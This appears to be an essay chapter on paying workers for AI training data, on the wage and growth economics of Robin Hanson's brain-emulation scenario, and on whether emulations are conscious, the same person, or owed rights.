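A specialised system has fewer contributors, so each could in principle earn much more. But it matters a great deal how one divides the money. Imagine 100 accountants whose records train a system. Perfect knowledge of the job would earn $10 million a year, and each accountant's records supply 5% of whatever the system still lacks. The system's annual revenue with n accountants is

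R(n) = $10 million × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

With all 100, that is about $9.94 million. An equal division would give each of them $99,400. But a company bargaining with one accountant at a time would ask what it would lose without her. The first accountant's records are worth $500,000 on their own. With the other 99 already in the system, hers add only

R(100) − R(99) ≈ $3,100.

Since the accountants are all alike, the company can value each one's records as if she were the hundredth to contribute. If it paid each accountant the value her records add, it would pay about $310,000 in total, or 3% of the revenue. The total is small because losing any one accountant's records would barely affect the system, even though it depends almost entirely on the accountants as a group.

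This is the main weakness of paying people individually for data, and Cullen and colleagues prove a stronger result. When workers are alike and their data are perfect substitutes, individual owners receive none of the gains from AI, however well they bargain. They can end up worse off than if AI didn't exist, because every sale of data strengthens the firm's position in wage talks with everyone else. Yet individual ownership was the most popular of the three policies the researchers offered workers, with 70% in favour.

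An accountant would do better if she were the only one who could recognise a particular fraud. The system would lose that ability without her, so she could charge for it. Individual payments would therefore go mostly to a few people with rare skills, and the towel folders would get close to nothing.

### Bargaining as a group

Cullen and colleagues recommend that workers own their data collectively, so that the firm can't use anyone's data if talks fail. In the example, the 100 accountants could then withhold the whole $9.94 million. If they split it evenly with the company, each would receive about $49,700 a year. If each bargained alone and got half of what her own records add, she would receive about $1,600. In their model, collective ownership leaves both the workers and the firm better off than they would be without AI. But the model leaves out disagreements within the union, where the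 accountant who can spot the rare fraud might well object to an equal share.

The bigger difficulty is that the company may be able to buy training examples elsewhere. If 5,000 hours of examples from contractors would train an equally good system, they would cost a one-time $425,000 at $85 an hour. No company would pay a union almost $5 million a year for the same thing. The union's bargaining power therefore depends on knowledge that outsiders don't have, such as how the firm's clients behave and which of its rules people routinely ignore. It would be weakest over general professional skills, which Mercor sells.

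Hollywood actors had a stronger bargaining position, because a studio that wants a particular star can't hire a substitute. After a strike in 2023, their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica. If the replica is made during a job and the studio uses it in place of the actor, the studio generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. An accountants' union could ask for the same terms, but it would be harder to tell which accountant a system was replacing, and for how many days.

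### A voice, a text and a skill

American law gives the actors some protection even without a union. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice, including AI imitations. A California law in force since 2025 covers contract terms that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done. Such a term is unenforceable if the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person.

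These laws protect what makes someone recognisable. If a company sold a bookkeeping assistant with the accountant's face and voice, she might have a case. She probably wouldn't if the assistant had a neutral voice and another name but had learned from her how to spot false invoices, even though the company would then have taken much more from her.

Copyright doesn't cover the skill either. It protects the way someone expresses an idea, but US law expressly excludes procedures and methods of operation. In the leading case, *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining a new bookkeeping system stopped others from copying the explanation but not from using the system.

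Recent cases have been about whether developers may copy texts to train AI. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. One found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. The other ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, but added that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million titles. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The settlement compensates for how Anthropic obtained the books and doesn't establish that a company owes anything for what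 a model learns from a book the company has bought.

The same article covers an appeals court ruling from September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court found that this wasn't fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use is still open. The claim belonged to Westlaw's owner, not to the lawyers it employs to write the summaries.

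| What a company copies | Main legal protection in the US | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Her face or voice | Likeness and replica laws, which vary by state | The accountant |
| An article she wrote at home | Copyright, limited by fair use | The accountant |
| A memo she wrote as part of her job | Copyright, limited by fair use | Her employer |
| The firm's confidential client list | Trade secret law | Her employer |
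| Her ability to spot a false invoice | None of these | Nobody |

She also benefits from the last row, because nobody owns a general skill. She can take it to a new employer, and a trainee can learn it by watching her without paying anyone. Supporters of a law that made companies pay for every skill they learned from a person would need to explain why a trainee shouldn't pay too. One possible answer is that a trained model can be copied thousands of times, while a trainee adds only one accountant, but copyright law wasn't designed to draw that distinction.

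For now, an accountant who is teaching an AI her job can best protect her skill with a contract. Before the recording starts, she can ask for a completion bonus or a share of the savings, and refuse to label any examples until she has it in writing, because she will have nothing left to withhold once the system works.

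## Wages and society if whole workers could be copied

A company that trains a system on the accountant's records copies only part of what she can do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson asked what would happen to pay if a company could copy the whole worker. He returned to the question in 2008 and in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about a world where most workers are emulated people, whom he calls "ems". He assumes that emulation is cheap and applies ordinary economics to it. In *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complains that technologists who foresee a machine in detail usually predict its social effects from amateur intuition.

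### How copying sets the wage

Suppose an emulated accountant charges $200 an hour and costs $40 an hour to run. An investor offers to lend her the money for a copy's hardware. On Hanson's reasoning, she will agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living after paying its rent and the loan. The copy undercuts other accountants to win clients, and it can agree to further copies on the same terms. Pay keeps falling until nobody who can do the work will accept less. Even if most accountants refuse long before that, their pay will still fall, because copies of the few who agree can supply the whole market.

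If those few want nothing beyond their costs, the wage settles where

w = n × r + F / (N × H).

Here w is the hourly wage, n is the number of processors one copy needs, and r is the hourly rent of a processor. F is the cost of scanning the accountant and training her for the job, N is the number of copies, and H is the number of hours each copy works. The first term is the cost of running one more copy. The second is that copy's share of the scanning and training cost.

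In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson works out that a machine's rent has to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. With 5% interest and computer prices that halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year, a $1 million machine has to earn about $400,000 a year, or $45 an hour if it runs nonstop.

Even Hanson's critics tend to accept this step. The economist Eli Dourado writes in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that Hanson gets the straightforward economics exactly right, though he thinks people's behaviour may complicate it. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's who dislikes much of the book, accepts it too. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan writes on the economics site Econlib that this theory has been wrong about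 biological people for centuries, but would finally hold once people can copy minds.

### From $40,000 an hour to $40

On the earlier estimate of 20,000 processors at $2 an hour each, an em would cost $40,000 an hour, and nobody would copy an accountant at that price. The price would have to halve about ten times (2^10 = 1,024) to reach $40 an hour, and when that happens depends on how long each halving takes.

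| Time for the cost to halve | Years to reach $40 an hour | Year, counting from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 2036 |
| 2 years | 20 | 2046 |
| 3 years | 30 | 2056 |
| 4 years | 40 | 2066 |

All these inputs are illustrative. The number of processors matters less than the halving time, because doubling the number of processors to 40,000 adds only one more halving.

Processors have to become much more efficient as well as cheaper. The 20,000 processors draw up to 14 megawatts, which costs $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chips were free, the electricity would cost 35 times the $40 target. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so there seems to be plenty of room for improvement.

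The em economy also requires a working emulation, which Schons doesn't expect before the late 2040s. If costs halve every two years, the first ems would be about as cheap as human accountants, and they could take over jobs as fast as factories could supply hardware. If costs halve every four years, an em would cost about $900 an hour in 2048, and companies would copy only people whose time was worth that much. The later emulation arrived, the more sudden the change would be, which is why Hanson, like Eckersley and Sandberg, argued against delay.

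### A few people, copied very many times

The cost of scanning and training favors whoever has the most copies. Suppose it costs $10 billion to scan and train an accountant. If a million copies of her each work 10,000 hours, or about five years, recovering that cost adds $1 to the hourly wage. With only 1,000 copies, it adds $1,000. A slightly better accountant scanned a few years later would struggle to win enough work to catch up.

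In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson expected investors to look for people who would be flexible, cooperative and productive even while living "a short, hardscrabble, childless, and alien life". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives his later estimate that about 1,000 originals would each have billions or perhaps trillions of copies. He conceded in 1994 that a family of copies might do badly in trades that need creativity, because its members think alike.

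Many copies would exist for only one task. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives examples in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). An employer could save an accountant's mind on a morning when she has slept well and just come back from a holiday. It then starts 1,000 copies, each of which closes one client's books and ends that evening, while the original goes on holiday again. Every copy remembers a life of leisure, although 99.9% of the workforce is always at work. Hanson thinks ems would come to see the end of such a copy as no worse than forgetting a party, because those who minded would agree to fewer copies and become rare.

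This works only if the job doesn't depend on what the worker learned the day before. When a reader of Caplan's criticism asked why anyone would leave an em running after a task, Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers.

Copies that kept running could retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and she has saved $10. A bond paying 1% earns her 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed forever, though she experiences only one week every twenty years. But on the hardware described earlier, most of the cost comes from holding her synapses in fast memory, so she would save that much only by moving to slower, cheaper storage.

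Hanson also expects many working ems to run about a thousand times faster than people. Present processors could probably run them at only five times human speed, so this part of his scenario needs better hardware, not just cheaper hardware.

### Whether people would agree, and whether that would matter

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so each original has to give up her body for good. Few people would, but one in a million worldwide is more than 8,000 people, and his economy needs about 1,000 originals. Most of those 8,000 would lack the skills that investors want, which might leave some trades without a volunteer. An existing em could then learn the trade, and Hanson expects this wherever the wage would repay the cost of learning.

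Caplan (2016) doubts that the copies would have much say in what happened to them. He thinks most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. He expects whoever controlled the first scans to choose docile people and treat their copies as slaves. He also expects people to treat copies worse than they treat other mammals, and compares this to how people treat characters in a video game.

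His economic argument is that slave owners in the past didn't know how much each slave could do, so if they set a high quota, they mostly punished people who couldn't have met it. An em's owner could run a few dozen copies of the accountant under threat of death, see what they achieved, and then demand the same of all the others.

Hanson answered in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, that a worker's ability is only one of the things a boss can't see. A boss can see whether a galley slave is rowing. Test copies of an accountant would show how many invoices she can check in an hour, but not whether a particular client's invoices deserved a second look. If she noticed something odd and kept quiet out of resentment, nobody would know to punish her. Hanson argues that this is why slaves in skilled trades were treated better than field slaves, and why most emulated workers would be too.

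Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear physicists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. This is only one case, but it counts against Hanson's argument because few jobs are more complex. Hanson also relies on a quick reading of the history of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, raised a practical objection to Caplan's view. He noted that a human owner who checked on fast ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years as the ems experience time.

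Alexander worries that employers wouldn't even need docile volunteers, because they could adjust the copies. They might apply a simulated stimulant to only some parts of the brain, or control its reward centre, until the accountant could think only about the books. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that breaks improve productivity for reasons besides motivation, and that a wandering mind finds problems it wasn't asked to look for. The accountant's hunch about a nervous client is an example. But employers could test each adjustment on thousands of copies and would presumably keep the profitable ones. Hanson's reply covers only the early em era, and he says he can't offer long-term assurances.

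The outcome of these disputes matters a great deal to the ems but has less effect on wages. In his 2008 article, Hanson considered ems who were slaves, illegal workers, free tenants or free debtors, and concluded that cheap copying would affect human wages in much the same way in every case. When a free em earns barely more than the cost of her hardware, an owner gains little by enslaving her.

The answer affects how much of the rest of the book to believe. Caplan checked five random pages and judged 80% of the claims wrong. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63% as wrong from the same judgements, and blamed half of those on Caplan's assumption that ems would be almost literally robots.

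### Whether laws or agreements could hold wages up

The copies might agree not to work for less than $60 an hour when they cost $40 to run. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many members to have, so that they could control prices. The loyalty that makes copies of one person a possible danger would also help them keep such an agreement. But another family that charged $59 could take all their clients, so the agreement would have to include every family able to learn the job. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) says ems could restrain competition somewhat, though less than they would like, and asks whether wages would then be 1% or 50% above subsistence, which in this example would be $40.40 or $60 an hour.

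Governments could also ban copying or set a minimum wage. Hanson argued in 2008 that cheap workers would be so valuable that a black market would develop unless governments everywhere enforced the ban harshly. He preferred that they tax ems and give the money to people who had lost their wages. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

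He may underestimate enforcement in the early years, when an em's power use would reveal it and the first few companies would have a lot to lose. By the time an em cost $40 an hour, her hardware would draw less than 400 kilowatts, which a large office building could hide. So a law seems able to delay the fall in wages, and perhaps to prevent it for services that clients can't buy from abroad.

Scarce land or energy wouldn't help ems much. If more expensive electricity raised the accountant's running cost from $40 to $60, her wage would have to rise to $60 too, but the extra $20 would go to the power company.

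### How fast such an economy could grow

If an economy keeps adding machines without enough workers to use them, it gains less from each added machine. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson argues that brain emulations would remove this limit, because factories could make hardware for new workers as fast as they made other machines.

His growth model puts numbers on the effect. Output is

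Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent shows how strongly output responds to that input. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of 0.347. While only people can supply labour, output grows each year by

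(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%.

Once computers can supply labour as well, labour's exponent joins that of computers:

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, because labour growth now depends on the falling price of computers rather than the birth rate.

The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs less than doubles output, as would happen if something such as land stayed fixed. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.3 would tighten that limit and lengthen the doubling time to almost three years. Growth would also be slower if customers insisted on humans for some services. With an exponent of 0.05 for jobs that only humans can do, Hanson gets a doubling time of 27 months, and human wages rise with output. A waiter whom rich customers preferred to a robot could be paid very well, but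 this wouldn't raise the pay of ems.

The book goes much further and assumes that the economy doubles every month. One reason is that today's factories can produce machinery worth as much as their own in one to three months. Another is that growth became 60 to 250 times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. In a 2008 article, Hanson says that a similar jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.

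On Econlib in 2016, Caplan called the prediction that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim", and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. He pointed to zoning, natural resources and many other things that slow construction. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answered on Econlib that an economy doubling every month would meet new bottlenecks faster and faster.

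Caplan is more convincing on whether the economy would double every month. Two earlier jumps in growth are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's own model gives a doubling time of 18 months. That model also assumes that factories can build machines instantly. But its tenfold increase in growth doesn't depend on the historical pattern, and Caplan's list of obstacles doesn't show that growth would stay below twice today's rate. Wages would fall even without fast growth if copies were cheaper than people.

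Bill Woolsey, another of Caplan's readers, asked what all these ems would produce. Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. If so, much of the growth would consist of more ems, and output could double without making any particular em better off.

### What biological people would live on

At $40 an hour, a human accountant could still match an em's price and live on the money. If the price halved three more times, it would fall to $5. Hanson therefore expects people to live mainly on what they own. They own everything at the start, and if they keep a constant share of the capital, their income grows with the economy. A $200,000 pension fund growing at the 45% rate in his model would pass $1 million in less than four years.

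A neighbour with no savings would lose a salary and gain nothing. Dourado also concludes that anyone without capital would live at subsistence. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. They would have to do this before wages fell, because afterwards nobody would pay much for a share of their wages. Hanson also expected some people to wait too long and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

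Caplan objects that wealth might not be safe. If ems live through thousands of years in one human year, about a hundred generations of them pass. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over the year would be

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

This depends heavily on how fast ems run. At five times human speed, a human year would contain about a fifth of a generation, and the chance would be 0.1%. Hanson answers that he offered only a reasonable hope. He compares biological people to today's pensioners, whom workers don't rob, partly because doing so would endanger the laws that protect everyone else's property. That gives ems a reason to leave people alone as long as both groups use the same courts and banks.

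### What survives if other AI comes first

Hanson later backed up his guess that emulation would come first with an informal survey. He asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far the field had moved toward human abilities in that time. In *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book of the same name, he said they typically answered 5 to 10%, which implied another two to four centuries. Alexander objected that Hanson was ignoring large surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and language models have since borne Alexander out.

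Hanson has continued to discuss the scenario. In *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. He gave another talk on the subject, *The Age of EM* (2026), for the Foresight Institute. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his more general forecast that the world economy will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries and then double every few months or faster.

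The em economy requires ems to be the cheapest machines that can do human work. Each copy of a leading language model uses 8 to 16 chips and costs $16 to $32 an hour. If such a model could do all of the accountant's work, no client would pay an em more than $32 an hour for it. Cheaper hardware wouldn't help ems compete, because it would make the language model cheaper too. Ems would find work only where they needed less hardware than the AI, or where clients wanted a human mind.

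The wage formula also applies to AI agents, with a smaller n, and Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can replace a worker. Ems and AI agents differ mainly in how many tasks they can do. An accurate em could do nearly everything its original could do at a desk, so ems would enter almost every office job at once. AI agents are excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

Coey (2026) models production with two tasks, one that AI can do and one that it can't. Output is the smaller of the two amounts, Y = min(A, B). Suppose a finished audit needs one set of checked figures (A) and one meeting with the client (B). If AI makes checked figures almost free, the number of audits depends on the number of meetings, and people who are good at meetings earn more. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, also expects that many jobs will still need people, and that there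 will be more leisure overall and no mass unemployment. Both views are plausible as long as there are still necessary tasks that AI can't do. But an em or a sufficiently good AI agent could also hold the meeting, and then only a preference for human company would protect the people who hold meetings.

| Hanson's conclusion | What it depends on | Does it apply to AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to the cost of running a copy | Cheap copying | Yes, for each task they can do |
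| A few originals do most of the work | High training costs and cheap copying | Yes, with a few models in place of a few people |
| Copies exist for one task | Cheap copying and deletion | Yes |
| Growth speeds up about tenfold | Copies that can do nearly all work | Only when they can do nearly all work |
| People live on what they own | Wages below what humans need | Only when few human tasks are left |
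| Workers need rest and hold grudges | Human minds | Not necessarily |
| Selection favours people who value a hard life | Human minds that can refuse | No |

The last row also matters for wages. If every capable volunteer insisted on evenings off, ems' pay would stop falling somewhere above the cost of their hardware. If an AI agent makes no such demand, only the market power of the company that owns it can keep its price up.

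## Whether an emulation is the same person, and what it would be owed

Suppose the accountant's emulation starts up, recalls everything in the sealed envelope and says that it feels fine. The laboratory would know that her memories had survived, but not whether the program felt anything, whether it was her, or whether anyone had the right to switch it off. These are separate questions, since a copy could be conscious without being her. The laboratory would have to decide how to treat the copy while philosophers still disagreed about the other questions.

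### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers defends the principle that two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation in fine enough detail, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs.

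Suppose he is wrong, and a silicon copy that worked exactly like the accountant's brain would feel nothing. A surgeon could turn her into that copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, much as Moravec's surgeon replaced clumps of neurons. Imagine she is watching a basketball game during the surgery, with players in bright red and yellow. Her experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.

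If her consciousness vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron takes her from a full view of the game to nothing at all. The surgeon could switch her consciousness on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. If her consciousness fades, there is a stage at which she sees only a tepid pink. But the chips send the same signals that the neurons did, so she still says, and believes, that the red is dazzling. She would be conscious and rational, yet wrong about almost everything she felt. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely too, and concludes, without claiming a proof, that the silicon copy would probably be conscious.

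*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) states a cruder version of the argument, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing all of them makes none. By that reasoning, a heap of sand would still be a heap after losing every grain. Chalmers avoids this mistake by allowing that experience might fade and asking what that would be like.

Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes another possibility, that a vivid experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, just as water is H2O and not any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace more of the brain, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there would be no fact about whether the accountant was conscious, and she would never have a dim experience to be wrong about. This works only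 if something can be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen considers the assumption about whole-brain patterns the weakest part of his reply. He concludes only that people should be less confident that consciousness can exist in very different materials.

Even if Chalmers is right, his principle covers only copies detailed enough to share all the original's behavioral dispositions. A copy whose synapses are fixed can't learn as the original does, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

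### Living cells, physical causes and bodies

Bekkers and Ciaunica, who wrote the paper on unplugging machines, reject the idea that neurons cause consciousness. They hold that a subject of experience must maintain its own boundary, as living things do. On this view, a program isn't a subject of experience even if it begs to stay on. Their position defeats the replacement argument only for someone who accepts their "biological idealism", in which physical events are appearances in a field of experience.

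*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* raises a narrower objection about how computers work. It argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, whereas a duplicate has the same relevant physical properties and causal processes. Chalmers's surgeon installs a separate chip for every neuron and connects the chips as the neurons were, but on the hardware described earlier, one processor would work through the equations for 4.3 million neurons. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on physical causes could therefore believe that the surgeon's patient was conscious but doubt that the program was. Some of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed preferred neuromorphic machines, which have physical artificial neurons, for roughly this reason.

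Most of the experts nevertheless thought that an ordinary brain simulation could probably have experiences. Philosophers of mind are more divided. In a 2020 survey that Caviola and Saad cite, functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view, but only 36% accepted it or leaned towards it.

Anders Sandberg suggested in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious. But an accurate emulation would say "yes" whether or not it felt anything, because it would reproduce the processes that make the original person say "yes". A "no" would be more informative, although it might only mean that the copy was faulty.

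Other critics think that the body is part of the self. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) accepts that a new body might reorganise a self, but suggests that an autobiographical self could in principle continue if its components and contents did. Zanichelli and colleagues report a similar argument, that people can lose limbs or receive artificial cochleas without losing their core memories or becoming someone else. By that argument, any body that let the emulation act and sense the results would be enough, as long as the emulated brain could adapt to it, which it would do poorly if its synapses could not change.

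### One scan, two accountants

Suppose the emulation is conscious. Scanning produces a file, and an operator can run two copies of it. One copy goes to work for a client in Leeds and the other for a client in Lyon. Both remember the accountant's childhood and expect to go home to her flat.

On the psychological view of identity, a person survives as whoever continues her memories, intentions and character in the right way. Both copies of the accountant do. But she can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and by the evening each knows things the other doesn't. Defenders of the view often add that a person survives only if she has just one such successor. The accountant would then survive if the operator made one copy but die if he made two.

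In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this shows people are wrong to think identity is what matters in survival. The Leeds copy's memories and plans are the same whatever happens in Lyon. If starting one copy would be about as good as surviving, starting a second can't make the result as bad as death. On his account, psychological continuity matters instead, and there may be no further fact about which copy is really her.

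The biological view is simpler. On this view, the accountant is a living organism that dies when the fixative enters her blood vessels, and any copies are new people who remember her life.

| View | One copy, original destroyed | One copy, original survives | Two copies, original destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, no branching | She survives as the copy | She is the original, if the rule favours her own brain | She doesn't survive |
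| Biological | She dies | She is the original | She dies |
| Parfit's | What matters survives | What matters continues in both | What matters continues in both |

Some supporters of emulation accept branching and say that both copies continue the original person. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes their disagreement about whether a copy may be deleted. Some hold that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending either one is a death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

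Gradual replacement seems to many people a safer way to survive than scanning, because there is no moment when the patient stops and a copy starts. But suppose the surgeon keeps every neuron he removes and later reassembles them into a working brain. There are again two accountants, one with all the original cells and one with an unbroken stream of experience. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle which of them is the patient, because it concerns only whether the patient is conscious.

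### Hiring a copy without expecting to survive as one

An employer who only wants the accountant's job done doesn't need to know whether the copy is the same person. The accountant herself might be glad that a copy would finish her work and look after her family, even if she doesn't expect to wake up as the copy, just as she might be glad to leave her practice to a capable daughter.

Suppose a scan could copy a woman's brain without harming it, which no method that maps every synapse can yet do. She meets her copy, and a technician offers to kill her painlessly, since the copy has everything she has. She would probably refuse, even knowing that the copy was in good health. Destroying her brain during the scan would give the copy nothing extra, so if the copy's existence doesn't make her death acceptable to her after a harmless scan, it is hard to see why it should when the scan itself kills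 her.

Parfit would reply that she is too attached to her own body in the corridor, and that dying there is less bad than it seems. The case doesn't prove him wrong, but it suggests that anyone who would refuse the technician's offer should think hard before agreeing to a destructive scan.

Surveys show that opinion depends on whom one asks. Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in the field, as researchers, clinicians or funders for example, about the best possible emulation of themselves or of someone who had signed up. Sixteen (73%) at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival, and five (23%) leaned against or rejected it. The others were less sure:

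| Group | Would count as survival | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Biostasis practitioners, on emulation | 73% | 23% |
| Cryonicists, on emulation | About half | Not given |
| Philosophers, on teletransportation | 35% | 40% |

Teletransportation, which destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere, is a similar puzzle, except that the traveller still ends up with a biological brain. The practitioners are also few and hardly neutral, since many have spent years preserving brains. One of them pointed out that an emulation's reaction would not help settle whether the original person had survived, because a copy of an enthusiast would be delighted to have survived and a copy of a sceptic would be dismayed, whatever the truth was.

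### Damaged copies and emulated mice

A copy could deserve protection even if it were not a continuation of any person. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from scans of thousands of volunteers. Schons expects the first human emulation to be a composite of this kind. Early versions of Emma exist in a state like dreaming or psychosis. The company adjusts her by trial and error, erases her memories and deletes many versions of her. Later, it frightens her whenever she thinks something it dislikes.

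Bradley and Saad argue that the company's treatment of the emulation would probably wrong her in at least ten ways, including confinement, deception and unpaid work. A powerful emulation could be dangerous, but the company would have a weak claim to self-defence because it created the danger itself and deleted many versions while they were too confused to threaten anyone. Making her enjoy unpaid work wouldn't help much either, because the company would have manufactured her consent. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay such systems until someone has resolved these problems.

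*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* offers a general principle behind such judgements: if two beings deserve different moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain it. Bekkers and Ciaunica consider being made of silicon a relevant difference, but Chalmers does not.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, looks for a policy that people can follow without first agreeing on whether emulations have mental lives. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* reports his rule: unless people know otherwise, they should assume that an emulation has whatever mental life the original had. Researchers should treat an emulated mouse as they would have to treat a real one. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. The problem will arise first with animals, and Sandberg expected attempts to begin with pond snails and fruit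 flies and then move on to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

The rule is cheap to follow for emulated mice but could be very expensive for emulated people. Early scans may be flawed and could produce a person with brain damage. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to let a human patient with the same damage die, it would be wrong to unplug the emulation. Laboratories might accumulate patients whom they could neither cure nor learn from. At the earlier estimate of $350 million a year to run one emulation, ten such patients would cost $3.5 billion a year. A laboratory following the rule would therefore want very good evidence from animals before it started a human copy.

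Michael Cook, MercatorNet's editor, thinks that conclusions like these reduce the argument to absurdity and should make people doubt animal rights as well. But an obligation can be real even if it is hard to meet. His objection would be stronger if he had shown that the emulated patient couldn't suffer.

Politicians may not act on the rule. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within ten years of the first conscious computer, but little support for full civil rights. Their forecasts were about machine learning systems, though, and people might have more sympathy for an emulation that remembered its children.

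### Votes, debts and deletion

Laws rest on the assumption that one person stays one person. Sandberg told Live Science that cheap copying would break this assumption for contracts, marriages, criminal guilt, property and voting.

If each copy gets a vote, then once an emulation costs $40 an hour to run, a candidate who is 1,000 votes behind could pay $40,000 to run 1,000 copies of a loyal supporter for an hour each. At the present estimate of $40,000 an hour, the same fraud would cost $40 million. A country could instead divide one vote among all the copies of a person. That would stop the fraud, but two copies who had lived apart for thirty years would still have only half a vote each. A waiting period before a new copy could vote might be a reasonable compromise, since it would make the fraud much more expensive.

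Debts look easier. Suppose the accountant owes a bank $300,000 and makes ten copies. If every copy owed the full amount, the bank could collect $3 million. If none did, she could borrow money for a scan that kills her, and the bank would have nobody left to repay it. When several people sign for one loan, courts already let the lender pursue any of them but collect only once. The same rule could cover copies, who would have to settle their shares among themselves. The rule wouldn't work for crimes. If she had stolen from a client before the scan, all ten copies would remember doing it, and a court would have to decide whether to imprison ten people for one theft.

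Consent is the most serious problem, because the em economy described earlier relies on copies that agree to end after a day's work. Suppose the accountant signs such an agreement in the morning, and in the evening her copy asks to keep running. The copy never agreed on the biological view, because someone else signed, but on the psychological view she did agree and remembers doing so. Yet a patient who has agreed to a risky operation can still change her mind before it begins, and courts don't generally enforce a promise to die. So neither view gives the employer a good reason to delete a copy that objects.

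How bad deletion would be for a willing copy depends on what it loses. Sandberg describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup, without the memories it formed after the backup was made. A copy that has run for eight hours loses a working day, while one that has run for eight years may have married someone the restored emulation has never met. On Parfit's account, the loss grows with the time since the backup, but for those who think that each branch is a new person, even the eight-hour copy dies.

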